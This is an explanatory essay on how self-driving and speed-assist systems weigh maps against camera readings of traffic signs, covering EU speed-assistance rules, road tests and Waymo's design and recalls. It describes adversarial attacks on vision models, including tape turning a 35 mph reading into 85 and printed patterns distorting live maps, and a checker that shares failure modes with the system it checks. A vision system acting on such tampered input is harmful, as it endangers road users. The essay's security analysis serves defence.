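A crossroads may have a stop sign on each side road and none on the main road. A car on the main road can often detect the side roads' signs at an angle, and if it matches one of them to its own lane, it will stop unnecessarily. A car on a side road will drive through without stopping if it assigns its own sign to another road.

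*Navigational Rule Derivation* (2016) describes an algorithm that works out which road each sign applies to. An early version looked along each road leaving a junction and applied every sign in view to that road. This produced many spurious rules because the same sign could be in view along several roads. The final version first collects all the signs near the junction, then assigns each to a road. Mapmakers can also do this work in advance. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a German driving dataset whose maps link every sign and traffic light to the lanes it governs, so a car has to look up only the signs for its own lane.

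If the camera doesn't detect a sign that the map shows, the car needs to check whether the camera could have seen it, because a lorry or an overgrown branch may be in the way. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) uses lidar for this check when comparing maps with camera images. If the map places an object 25 metres away but the laser reflects off something at 15 metres in the same direction, the object is hidden, and the software leaves it out of the comparison. *LoDA* (2026), which compares lidar surveys of an Australian suburb from 2023 and 2025, also accounts for whether the scanner could have detected a change at a given distance and point density. The comparison should therefore have three possible results: the sign is there, the sign is missing from a place in clear view, or there isn't enough evidence to decide.

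### How much the camera's report should count

Suppose the map shows a stop sign and such entries are right 98% of the time. The camera has a clear view and reports no stop sign. With a clear view, it reports no sign at 1% of the places that have one and at 99% of the places that don't.

Out of 10,000 junctions where the map shows a stop sign, 9,800 have one, and the camera misses it at 98 of them. The other 200 have no sign, and the camera correctly reports none at 198. The map and camera therefore conflict at 296 junctions, and the sign is there at 98 of those, or about 33%.

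The general formula is Bayes' rule. If m is the probability that the map entry is right, a the probability that the camera reports no sign where there is one, and b the probability that it reports no sign where there is none, then the probability that the sign is there is

m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × b).

The result depends heavily on how good each source is. In the table, b is always 99%.

| Map entry is right | Camera misses a real sign | Chance that the sign is there after the camera reports none |
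|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 33% |
| 99.8% | 1% | 83% |
| 98% | 10% | 83% |
| 98% | 100% (successful attack) | 98% |

The 10% in the third row is realistic. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026), a study from Renault and the Université de Technologie de Compiègne, gives it as a typical miss rate for a car's front camera.

In the last row, an attacker has made the camera software miss the sign every time. The software then reports no sign whether or not one is there, so its report adds almost no information and the probability of a sign stays at the map's 98%. A lorry blocking the view has the same effect. The car cannot detect tampering with a sign it has missed, but its designers can allow for the possibility. If one real sign in 100 were doctored or permanently overgrown, the camera's overall miss rate would rise from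 1% to about 2%, and the 33% in the first row would become about 50%.

The accuracy of real map entries is harder to establish. Lambert and Hays divided six American cities into squares of 30 by 30 metres and counted how many had a change to their lanes or pedestrian crossings within five months. The rate ranged from 0.7 squares per 1,000 in Palo Alto to 7 per 1,000 in Pittsburgh. If stop signs changed as often, a map that was perfect five months ago would now be right about 99.9% of the time in Palo Alto and 99.3% in Pittsburgh. With the 1% camera, the chance that the sign is there would be about 94% in Palo Alto and 60% in Pittsburgh. These figures are rough, because Lambert and Hays did not count signs and no map starts out perfect. In many places the car would have nothing to look up. According to *Digitizing Traffic Control Infrastructure for Autonomous Vehicles (AV)*, a report on research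 from 2021 to 2023, most areas still lack a ready database of the precise positions of signs and signals.

### When the car should stop

At 33%, the sign is probably absent, but the car should still stop. Suppose that running a stop sign does 100 times as much harm as stopping needlessly, and let p be the probability that the sign is there. Driving on has an expected harm of 100 × p, and stopping has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − p). Stopping has less expected harm whenever p is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%.

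Stopping would still be the better choice under much less favorable assumptions. With the 1% camera, even a map entry that was right only half the time would justify stopping. At a 33% chance that the sign is there, stopping is justified as long as running the sign is at least about twice as bad as a needless stop.

A needless stop can still cause a collision, but the map makes a collision less likely. It gives the sign's expected location long before the camera could read the sign, so the car can begin to brake gently. As the car approaches, it may detect something that explains why the map and camera disagree, such as new traffic lights. Such evidence should count for much more than a failure to detect the sign, because a sticker can't easily imitate it.

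### A stop sign that the map lacks

In the reverse case, the camera detects a stop sign where the map shows none. A road crew may have put up a temporary sign, or someone may have put up a fake one. Suppose one in 1,000 junctions without a stop sign on the map has a real one. Suppose also that the camera detects 99% of real signs and raises a false alarm at 1% of junctions without one. Among 100,000 junctions with no stop sign on the map, the camera detects 99 of the 100 real signs and raises about 999 false alarms, so a detected sign has about a 9% chance of being real.

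By the same 1% threshold, the car should stop here too. But it would make ten needless stops for every necessary one, compared with two when the map shows a sign and the camera does not. These stops would also happen at places where the driver behind does not expect them.

If only one place in a million on a motorway has a real stop sign, the chance that a reported one is real falls to about 0.01%. A sudden stop in fast traffic may also be as dangerous as running a stop sign, which would raise the threshold for braking from 1% to 50%. This supports Fraunhofer IKS's advice not to brake for such a sign unless cones or barriers suggest that a road crew is at work.

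If only the map shows a stop sign, the car should plan to stop. If only the camera detects one, the car should slow down at once and look for evidence that does not depend on the sign's appearance. Lidar can show whether there is a plate on a post, for instance, which would rule out a picture on a wall or on the back of a van. It would not rule out a fake sign on a real post, but at an ordinary junction the safest response to that is still to stop. A missing map entry is weaker evidence than an existing one, because a map is unlikely to include a sign that a crew put up this morning. If the car required the map to agree, it would run temporary stop signs, which drivers generally have to obey whatever a map shows.

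Nagao and Kashani propose a more drastic response to a sign that fails the check. Their system switches off at least some of the car's automated functions until a technician has serviced the car, and tells the driver that an unauthorised device has tampered with it. This makes sense against the attackers they were mainly concerned with, who corrupt the car's software or training data, for example through its diagnostics port. But an outdated database would produce the same mismatch, so one new stop sign could switch off these functions in every car with this system that passed it. Switching them off also depends on having a driver to take over.

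### Finding out that the map is wrong

Any disagreement may mean the map is wrong, and the car can report it. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues describe how a fleet could repair a map of traffic signs. When a car reports a change, a central server sends a "job request" to all cars entering that part of the map, and they upload the signs they detect. The server groups the detections by type and then by position, and adds, moves or removes signs on the map. The request stays open until the new map is good enough to send to the fleet.

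A simulation tested this on a 1.2-kilometre urban road with 33 signs, using typical error rates for cameras. The F1 score, which penalizes both missing and false signs and is 1 for a perfect list, rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. Beyond roughly 30 cars, only the positions of the signs continued to improve. Grouping by type first was important because several signs often share a post. In the comparison of grouping methods, it raised the score from 0.71 to 0.91 with 50 cars.

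The simulation removed detections at random, so different cars missed different signs. If a sign were doctored or overgrown, many cars would miss the same one. Thirty missed detections would then look like thirty confirmations that the sign was gone, and the server might delete a real stop sign from the map. The map, which was supposed to catch the camera's error, would then contain the same error. A more cautious server would require something more before deleting a stop sign, such as a lidar scan showing that the post is gone or a person's approval.

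Researchers have also trained models to detect changes directly, by comparing the map with the camera image. Lambert and Hays collected over 200 drives past real changes to lanes and crossings. Their main model correctly classified 67% of the views with a change and 78% of those without, an average of 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that it was not accurate enough to use in a car. They estimated that only about one in 18,000 map squares a car encounters has changed. At these rates, the model would raise about 6,000 false alarms for every real change it detected.

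Later results are not clearly better. In 2025, Du and colleagues reported that RTMap detected 48.9% of real changes and was right about 66% of unchanged scenes. The changes were all pedestrian crossings that had appeared or disappeared. RTMap's overall score of 57.4% was slightly better than the 54.1% of an earlier method on the same test, but not far above guessing. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls reliably detecting every local change an open problem.

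Real road changes are rare, so researchers mostly train models on artificial ones. Lambert and Hays's model scored 84% on artificial changes, 12 percentage points more than on real ones. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, tried to narrow this gap by editing accurate maps by hand into plausible outdated versions and recording every edit, such as an added lane or a changed marking. Models trained on these maps lost less accuracy on real changes than models trained on script-altered maps. Wild and colleagues also scored the changed and unchanged parts of each map separately. Most of an old map is still correct, so a model that simply copied it would otherwise score well.

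Even a correct alarm does not repair the map. *SceneEdited* (2025) points out that a model may mark roughly where something has changed without giving the exact shape or position that the new map needs. Most of this research deals with lanes and crossings. Lambert and Hays left changes to traffic signs to the car's ordinary detection software. For a stop sign, that software relies on the camera that the map was supposed to check.

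### Maps that the car builds as it drives

Another way to deal with stale maps is to build a new one continuously. A model uses images from cameras all around the car to draw the road's edges, lane lines and crossings as seen from above. This map is never months out of date, and it costs much less than sending out survey vehicles. Carmakers including XPeng and Li Auto have adopted the method, according to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

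A live map has practical drawbacks for checking a stop sign. It usually contains no signs, and *Persistent Autoregressive Mapping with Traffic Rules for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls existing methods "semantically blind" to traffic rules. Its range is also short. RTMap covers 36 metres ahead, but a car braking gently from 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop. Gomez, Jaenal and colleagues (2026) consider the usual range too short for safe planning, and in *Generation of Vectorized Maps Beyond Vehicle View* they trained a model to continue the map beyond what the car can see. The continuation is a plausible guess about the road, so it cannot confirm that a particular sign exists.

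Better models may solve both problems, but a live map built from the same cameras would still not be an independent source. A dirty lens, a lorry or low sun can hide the sign from the map-building model as well as the sign detector, and the same sticker may fool both.

Treating the live map as independent of the camera could be worse than not having it. Suppose the stored map, which is right 98% of the time, shows a stop sign, but neither the camera's sign detector nor a live map that includes signs shows one. If the detector misses 1% of signs, its result alone leaves a 33% chance that the sign is there. Counting the live map as a separate result with the same miss rate lowers the calculated chance to 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the car drives through. But if both results come from the same images and always fail together, the live map adds no information, and the correct probability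 is still 33%.

Lou and colleagues showed that someone at the roadside can alter the live map a car builds from its cameras. They found that two widely used models tend to draw roads as symmetrical. Even without interference, one of them, VectorMapNet, drew 60 out of 100 asymmetrical scenes, such as forks, as symmetrical. Shining a torch into the camera or placing a printed pattern beside the road made this error more likely. In tests on recorded drives, the attacks made the planned route unreachable in up to 44% of scenes by removing the turn from the map. Attacks aimed at causing collisions sent up to 27% of planned paths into the real edge of the road. They also reproduced the mapping error at five places with a test vehicle. Further training on asymmetrical roads made the models more robust.

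These attacks changed the shape of the road and did not involve stop signs, but they show that the camera is a single point of failure for a live map. Lou and colleagues also warn that a car that uploads a false map to a shared map can mislead every other car using the shared map.

Developers can make a live map more independent by adding information from other sources. *SatMap* (Mazumder, 2026) adds satellite maps, and *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) adds aerial photographs. A lorry in front of the car or a sticker on a sign doesn't affect the view from above. That view can show lanes and perhaps a painted stop line, but it can hardly show the face of a sign, and it too can be out of date.

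Earlier drives along the same road are another source. RTMap combines the live maps from several passes into a stored one. On straight roads, its average precision, a measure of how much of the road a model draws correctly, was 45.6% with two passes and 57.6% with three, compared with 39.9% for the best single-pass method. If the stored map also included signs, a pass from last month could reveal a sticker that someone put up yesterday. Earlier passes would not help if a hedge had hidden the sign every time.

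## The taped speed limit sign and Europe's camera and map systems

Many ordinary cars combine a camera with a map to tell the driver the speed limit. In some, the limit also sets the cruise control speed, so a misread sign can change how fast the car drives. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a report from the security company's research team, describes how a strip of black tape about two inches long made a Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph and start accelerating.

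### A strip of tape on a 35 mph sign

The researchers first repeated the stop-sign sticker attack on their own classifier, which was connected to a webcam. Cars on sale at the time did not brake for stop signs, so the team switched to speed limit signs and made the classifier read 35 mph as 45. They then tested signs with stickers on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, whose cameras, supplied by Mobileye, read 35 as 85. The team gradually reduced the stickers to one strip of tape, and the camera still misread the sign. The strip lengthened the middle bar of the 3, making it look more like an 8.

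To make the car accelerate, the driver had to double-tap the cruise control lever, which told the car to adopt the limit it had misread. This seemed to work only on the first version of the feature. The car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) therefore overstates the result by reporting that both cars sped up by that much. McAfee did not consider the trick a serious risk to motorists. Its head of threat research, Steve Povolny, thought attackers were unlikely to use it before cars became truly autonomous, according to Beene's *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (2020).

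McAfee also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not misread the sign. The team called this testing "very limited", and a camera that reads a sign correctly with one strip of tape may still misread it with another. Mobileye told the researchers that its newer cameras handled such cases. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla planned to change the older system, which was still in many Teslas.

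Mobileye publicly replied that the altered sign could fool a person too, and that it did not regard this as an attack on the camera. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. The two statements are compatible, because people who missed the tape could have read either 35 or 85, and McAfee did not report asking which number they saw. But a driver who read 85 would be unlikely to drive that fast on a road built for 35, whereas the Tesla had no comparable check to stop it from acting on the number.

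Mobileye also argued that it had designed the camera to assist a driver. It said autonomous cars would check the camera's readings against other sources, such as maps built from many cars' data. This is the same remedy as for the doctored stop sign, but it did not help the Teslas, whose cruise control already acted on the camera's reading.

### What a plausibility check would have caught

A plausibility check tests whether a reading makes sense for a given place, without needing to know the exact limit there. The simplest version discards any number that is not a legal limit in the country. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, has called for such a filter after its testers saw cars display limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph on British roads (Salisbury, 2026, *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*).

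That filter would not have caught the Tesla's error. One American road, a toll road in Texas, had an 85 mph limit in 2020, so a list of legal American limits would have to include it. A check against the type of road would have worked, since 85 mph is an absurd limit for any road where a highway authority would post 35. The check would need only a rough map that separates towns, country roads and motorways. Such a map goes out of date slowly because roads seldom change from one type to another.

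A few misreadings show how much each kind of check can catch. The Belgian example is hypothetical, but a bar across the 3 could turn a 30 km/h sign into 80 in the same way, and Belgium uses both limits.

| Misreading | List of the country's legal limits | Type of road | Exact limit on a current map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British sign read as 100 mph | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| An American 35 mph sign read as 85 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
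| A 30 km/h sign in a Belgian town read as 80 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| An American 35 mph sign read as 45 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

The last row shows the misreading that McAfee produced on its own classifier, which only a detailed map would reveal. But the map would conflict with the camera's reading just as much if the authorities had raised the limit to 45 last week and the map had not yet been updated.

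When the sign and the map disagree, a cautious cruise control system can use the lower of the two limits. A piece of tape could then slow the car but not make it speed. However, where the limit has been raised from 35 to 45 mph, the car would sometimes drive at 35 until the driver presses the accelerator or the map is updated. A forged low limit on a fast road would still be dangerous if the car braked hard for it, so the car should also slow down gently.

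### Europe's rule that the sign comes first

The European Union requires new cars to have Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA). The requirement took effect for new models in July 2022 and for nearly all new cars in July 2024, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026). ISA must work out the current speed limit, show it to the driver, and either warn a driver who exceeds it or hold the car's speed down. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch it off until the next time the car starts.

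The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the detailed requirements. Recital 4, one of the numbered explanations before the articles, allows a system to use cameras, maps and machine learning, but states that a real sign showing a number "should always take precedence over any other in-vehicle available information". Read literally, this would require a Tesla to accept the 85 on the taped sign even if its map were perfect.

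A recital in EU law explains a regulation and guides its interpretation, but does not itself create a duty. The duties are in the articles and annexes, and neither contains a general rule that signs outrank maps. However, the test in Annex I effectively gives signs priority. A car has to recognize every sign with a number that applies to it, and determine the limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign. Inspectors choose at least three different signs, including an electronic one, and the signs' positions must not be in the car's map at the start of the test. On a public road, inspectors have to use signs that differ from the usual ones or temporarily modify the existing ones. The car passes only if it displays the right number for every sign, so a car whose map could override an unfamiliar sign would fail.

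The European Commission gives roadworks as the reason for this test. A map updated yearly would probably never contain a limit that lasts only a week, but drivers still have to obey it. If the car followed an old map instead of the roadworks sign, it would show the driver a limit of 80 km/h where the actual limit was 50 and people were standing in the road.

The drawback is that the map may be unable to overrule a sign that someone has altered. Annex I exempts signs with damage or vandalism that materially affects their appearance, so a carmaker could let the map overrule a taped sign if the car could detect the tape. But the attack works because the camera reads the altered number as genuine, and the software can't distinguish a neat forgery from the modified sign that an inspector puts up for the test. The annex also allows inspectors to disregard some false readings caused by very lifelike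 signs that do not apply to the road.

The map is still useful even though the sign takes priority. If tape or a branch hides the sign completely, the camera has no reading, and the car can use the limit stored on the map. The car can also use the map to rule out signs for other roads, as with stop signs at a crossroads. For example, it can rule out the 50 km/h sign on a motorway exit, because the requirement covers only signs for the carriageway the car is on.

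A car could also treat the displayed limit and the cruise control differently. The regulation covers informing the driver, warning the driver and limiting the car's speed, but it does not require a car to accelerate because a sign shows a higher number. The display could therefore follow the sign, as the test requires, while the cruise control speeds up only if the map shows the same limit or the driver confirms it. In deciding whether to speed up, the car could still weigh the map and the camera by how often each is wrong, as it might for a stop sign.

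Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on its own does limited harm when it misreads a sign. If it reads too high a limit, the driver loses a warning. If it reads too low a limit, the driver gets a needless warning or the car slows by at most 3 metres per second every second, a rate that would take it from 80 to 30 km/h in just under five seconds. The driver remains responsible, and the Commission describes ISA as a "best-effort" system that need not interpret limits better than an average driver. This makes it easier to accept a rule of relying on the sign, though that rule would be a poor choice for a car with no driver.

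### Limits that no sign shows

A camera alone cannot always determine the speed limit, because many signs change the limit without showing a number. In Belgium, the sign at the entrance to a town generally means 50 km/h, although in some regions it means 30. The sign at the exit means 90 km/h, or 70 in some regions. A motorway sign means 120 km/h in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria. A crossed-out number means that the old limit has ended, and the driver must know the general limit for that kind of road.

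Even if a camera reads all these signs perfectly, the system still needs data on the country, sometimes the region, and the type of road. The camera may also miss the relevant sign because the car never passed it. A driver who turns out of a side street in the middle of a town has not passed the sign at the town's edge, and may drive some distance before reaching any sign. The Commission acknowledges that junctions and merging roads are hard for these systems and encourages governments to put up more signs there.

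Maps can supply this missing context, and the Commission suggests that the outlines of towns and the routes of the main motorways could be enough. It considers a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps the most reliable option, but it does not make maps compulsory. If the car cannot determine the limit because a sign is missing, hidden or ambiguous, it must notify the driver. It may still show an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside it.

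Some speed limits depend on the weather or the time of day, but the regulation lets the system ignore these conditions and assume the most common case. Map providers are more confident in the technology. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), a guideline from an industry association, claims that ISA systems can handle numbered, unnumbered and conditional limits, and can work in bad weather. The association wrote it partly because it feared that outside assessors who know little about maps would test them unfairly. Its members have an interest in the result, and ISA systems have performed worse in road tests than the guideline claims.

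### What a car has to get right

To approve a system, inspectors take the car on a drive of 400 kilometres over public roads, or at least 300 if the result has settled by then. At least a quarter of the route has to be on urban roads, a quarter on country roads and a quarter on motorways or similar roads, and at least 15% of it in darkness. The accuracy is simply

distance with the correct limit ÷ total distance × 100%.

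The car must score at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. Inspectors leave out stretches where the relevant sign was missing, partly hidden, badly placed or ambiguous, though the manufacturer can ask them to count such a stretch if the car got it right. The inspectors and the manufacturer agree on the outline of the route beforehand. If the system learns from driving, the manufacturer must not train it on any part of the route.

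These conditions suit a test meant to be fair to the manufacturer, but they exclude many of the places where a driver would most want help. The accuracy requirement does not apply in fog, heavy rain or snow, or when low sun blinds the camera. A car therefore passes if it shows the right limit on at least 90% of a fairly clean set of roads in decent weather.

The manufacturer has to maintain that accuracy for 14 years after building the car. If the system relies on a map, the manufacturer has to offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years and for a reasonable fee after that. Even if an owner installs every yearly update, the map can be almost a year out of date. After the free period, an owner who does not want to pay may keep a much older map, although the manufacturer is still responsible for the system's accuracy. The risk of outdated maps helps explain why the Commission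 did not want them to overrule signs.

### How often the displayed limit is wrong

In 2026 Thatcham Research published tests of three cars that it had driven for more than three weeks and just over 4,500 miles. It calculated the share of the distance over which each car showed the correct limit, as the European test does, and counted how often the car was right when the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives both sets of results.

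| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars were correct for more than 90% of the distance driven, which is the European threshold, yet the MG showed the wrong limit after about one change in four and the BMW after about one in ten. Thatcham did not count a delay of up to two seconds as an error, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

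The two measures differ because a wrong limit usually does not last long. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of changes but over 8.7% of the distance. If every error began at a change, the wrong limit stayed on the display for about a third of the average distance between changes. The figure was about a sixth for the BMW and a ninth for the Tesla. Either the display soon showed the right limit, or the errors occurred on short stretches of road. The second possibility matters more for safety, because a 300-metre zone outside a school barely affects the distance figure in a test that includes 100 kilometres of motorway.

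Measuring by changes treats large and small errors alike. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, said that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but much larger ones. One 50 mph error may be worse than two 10 mph errors, particularly if the car's cruise control follows the speed limit reading.

The Tesla did badly in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and had trouble with electronic signs, probably because of its cameras. Having both sources in the car had not made either one good. Thatcham estimates that the three systems represent about 10% of those in new cars. It tested on British roads, so its distance figures do not replicate the official European test, and three models are too few to give an average for the market. The results do show that a system can clear the 90% threshold and still be wrong often enough to annoy a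 driver.

*Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes a test by Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. In July 2026, the group drove about 400 kilometres with Tesla's supervised self-driving system, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches. The screen showed that the car had recognized the 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h anyway. On most of the 30 km/h stretches the group tested around Brussels, the car exceeded the limit, averaging 44 km/h.

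Here, the camera read the sign correctly, but the car still gave the driver the wrong limit. The usual limit in Belgian towns is 50 km/h, so the software may have given a map or a general rule priority over the sign, the reverse of what recital 4 recommends. This is only a guess, as Tesla did not respond to Reuters, but adding a second source does not help if the arbitration rule picks the wrong one. In September 2026, the company had published a study concluding that cars using the system do not speed excessively and keep pace with the traffic around them. Johanna.be is an advocacy group and was not carrying out an ISA approval test, but its choice of roads does not easily explain why a car would display the wrong limit beside a correctly recognized sign.

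### Why drivers switch it off

Al-Ani told Auto Express that these errors are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". Michael Passingham, a car expert at the British consumer organisation Which?, drove 11 new cars in three months and got a warning in one of them that he was 50 mph over the limit. He could see why so many people switch the systems off, though he had learned to live with how they behave. Switching them off is usually quick. According to Schwarzer's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, it takes one tap on the speed limit symbol in a Tesla, but the system comes back on the next time the car starts.

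A warning system designed to catch more speeding by accepting more false alarms may end up catching less, because drivers who lose patience and switch it off get no warnings at all. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, has put forward an estimate that ISA could eventually cut road deaths by 20%, but that figure depends on drivers leaving the system on.

Drivers do not seem to object to intelligent speed assistance (ISA) itself. In a 2025 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, more than 60% of drivers said they would accept audible and visual warnings when they speed, and about half would accept a system that slows the car, according to IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026). Road Safety GB's *UK drivers encouraged to use ISA in vehicles* reports that University of Sheffield researchers found British drivers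 would support ISA if they could override it and if its infrastructure was reliable. Both studies asked people what they would accept, and they may react differently after a month of wrong warnings.

Data from the cars should provide better evidence. Article 4 of the regulation requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance drivers have ISA switched on, and how often they override the limit it displays. The approval authorities had to pass the combined figures to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the following two years. These figures could show how many drivers switch the system off, but not whether they do so because it displayed a wrong limit.

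## Waymo's map, sensors and separate checking system

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. Europe's speed limit systems can rely on the driver for the last check, but a Waymo taxi has no driver to ignore a wrong limit or brake for a missed sign. The company therefore gives each car three kinds of sensors, along with a detailed map and separate software that checks every planned path before the car follows it. Waymo's recall filings describe several occasions when a car with this equipment still did the wrong thing, sometimes after detecting the danger.

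### Three kinds of sensor and a map

Each car carries cameras, lidar and radar, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes as redundant and complementary. The sixth and newest generation has fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth, but each camera has 17-megapixel resolution and a cleaning device. When something obscures a camera, the system uses lidar and radar to track the surroundings. The cars also carry microphones, which can often pick up a siren and its direction before any other sensor detects the emergency vehicle.

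Only the cameras can read a stop sign, so the car's second source of information about stop signs is its HD map. Waymo describes the map as "another input" alongside the sensors and compares it to a memory. The map helps in poor visibility and frees the onboard computer to process what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo evidently expects the car to obey a sign that the map lacks. It has not published a rule for when the map shows a stop sign but the cameras detect none. There may be no fixed rule, because a trained model can learn how much weight to give each input. The map's weight would then depend on how often the map was right in the training data, and nobody could look up that weight as they could a written rule.

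### From sensor data to a checked path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the car gets from sensor data to a path. One part of a large model combines camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the scene. This description identifies the objects and includes embeddings, which are strings of numbers that later parts of the model can use but people cannot easily read. A second, slower part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, checks the camera images for situations that need more reasoning. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside an empty lane, the first part may correctly detect that the lane is clear, while the second suggests turning round.

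A third part, the decoder, uses both results to predict what other road users will do, draw a live map of the road and propose a path. The validation layer then checks that path and blocks it if it would exceed physical limits, break traffic laws or risk a collision.

Suppose stickers hide a stop sign from the cameras and the decoder proposes driving straight across the junction. The validation layer could block this path, but only if it has data about the sign, perhaps from the stored map. If it relies on the list of signs from the first part of the model, the path will appear legal.

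Waymo calls the layer "independent" but does not say where the layer gets its information. In the earlier account, Waymo wrote that the model's explicit list of objects and road features makes safety validation possible, and that the decoder produces both paths and signals for validating them. At least part of the check therefore seems to depend on the same perception as the plan. Such a check could still catch a path that steers into a lorry the model has detected, but it would be much less useful if the model had missed the lorry or a sign.

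### Fewer models or more different ones

Waymo used to have separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. It now prefers a few large ones, and argues that the older design became impossible to maintain and depended on its engineers' brittle assumptions about what mattered. A large model can learn from all the data at once, and Waymo can train its parts together, using errors in the final path to correct the perception that led to them.

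Waymo builds its Driver, Simulator and Critic from one foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to several tasks, so more of the system can go wrong for the same reason. The Driver plans the path, the Simulator is where Waymo trains and tests the Driver, and the Critic looks for bad driving. Waymo first adapts the foundation model into a large "teacher" for each task, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate each teacher. If the foundation model represents flood water poorly, the Driver may handle it badly, the Simulator may rarely produce it, and the Critic may miss the mistake. Waymo says that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but a Critic built from the same model only partly removes that risk. Waymo also uses riders' complaints and human reviewers, which are more independent.

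By the formula for joint failures from Gottschalk and colleagues, two checks that each fail once in 1,000 cases, with a correlation of 0.05, fail together about 5 times in 100,000. Suppose those checks are two dissimilar models, and a developer replaces them with two that share a common ancestor. Each new model fails half as often, but the correlation rises to 0.5, so they fail together about 25 times in 100,000. At that correlation, each related model would have to fail a tenth as often as each dissimilar one for the joint failure rate to stay the same.

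These numbers are invented, and Waymo has published no correlation for its own system. Larger models and more data could conceivably bring a tenfold improvement. But Waymo's public case for fewer models is entirely about how good the models are, and a company that measures only that could make its cars less safe without noticing.

### The pole in the Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo issued a recall covering all 672 of its driverless cars, which meant updating their software and map, and reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

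According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once. The pole had to stand within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception software had to give the pole a low damage score, presumably an estimate of the harm that hitting it would do. The pole also had to lie in the car's intended path, with no other object nearby that the car would avoid.

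Perception gave the pole a damage score, so it must have detected the pole, and the failure was in how the car responded. Another lidar would have made no difference. The map and the damage score seem to be two sources under an "either" rule, in which the car avoids the pole if the map marks an edge or if perception rates the pole as dangerous. Neither source flagged the pole, and the car hit it.

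Philip Koopman, an American specialist in automated vehicle safety, disagrees that the map was at fault. The alley's whole surface was drivable except where utility poles stood, and the map showed it as drivable. He thinks the car correctly identified the pole, but its software treated hitting a utility pole as acceptable. That error would have applied to utility poles everywhere, and adding a road edge to the map was only a workaround.

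The filing supports most of this, but it does not confirm that the car identified the object as a utility pole, and Koopman says he is speculating about how the score came to be wrong. Waymo also told NHTSA that the new map would meet the company's specifications near poles by including a hard edge, which implies that the old map did not meet them. The old map may therefore have described the alley accurately and still have broken a company rule. Koopman is right that the wrong score was the more serious fault, because it endangers the car wherever the map lacks a hard edge, not just in this alley.

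The third and fourth conditions help explain how such an error could go unnoticed in testing. Koopman expects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and it came close to the pole only because it pulled over. Elsewhere, a bin or a parked car next to a pole would have made the car avoid both. Such accidental protection makes a system look safer in tests than it is.

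Waymo corrected both faults by changing how the software responds to poles and adding the missing edges to the map. Every affected car had both updates by 6 June 2024.

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects such water. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles.

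Again the car detected the hazard and responded wrongly. Slowing down usually helps when the evidence is uncertain, because it gives the sensors time to collect more. At the edge of the water there is no time left, so if the car still can't determine whether it can cross, it has to stop. If driving into deep water does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road, which raises that threshold and may be why the defect appeared only on fast roads, though the filing gives no cause.

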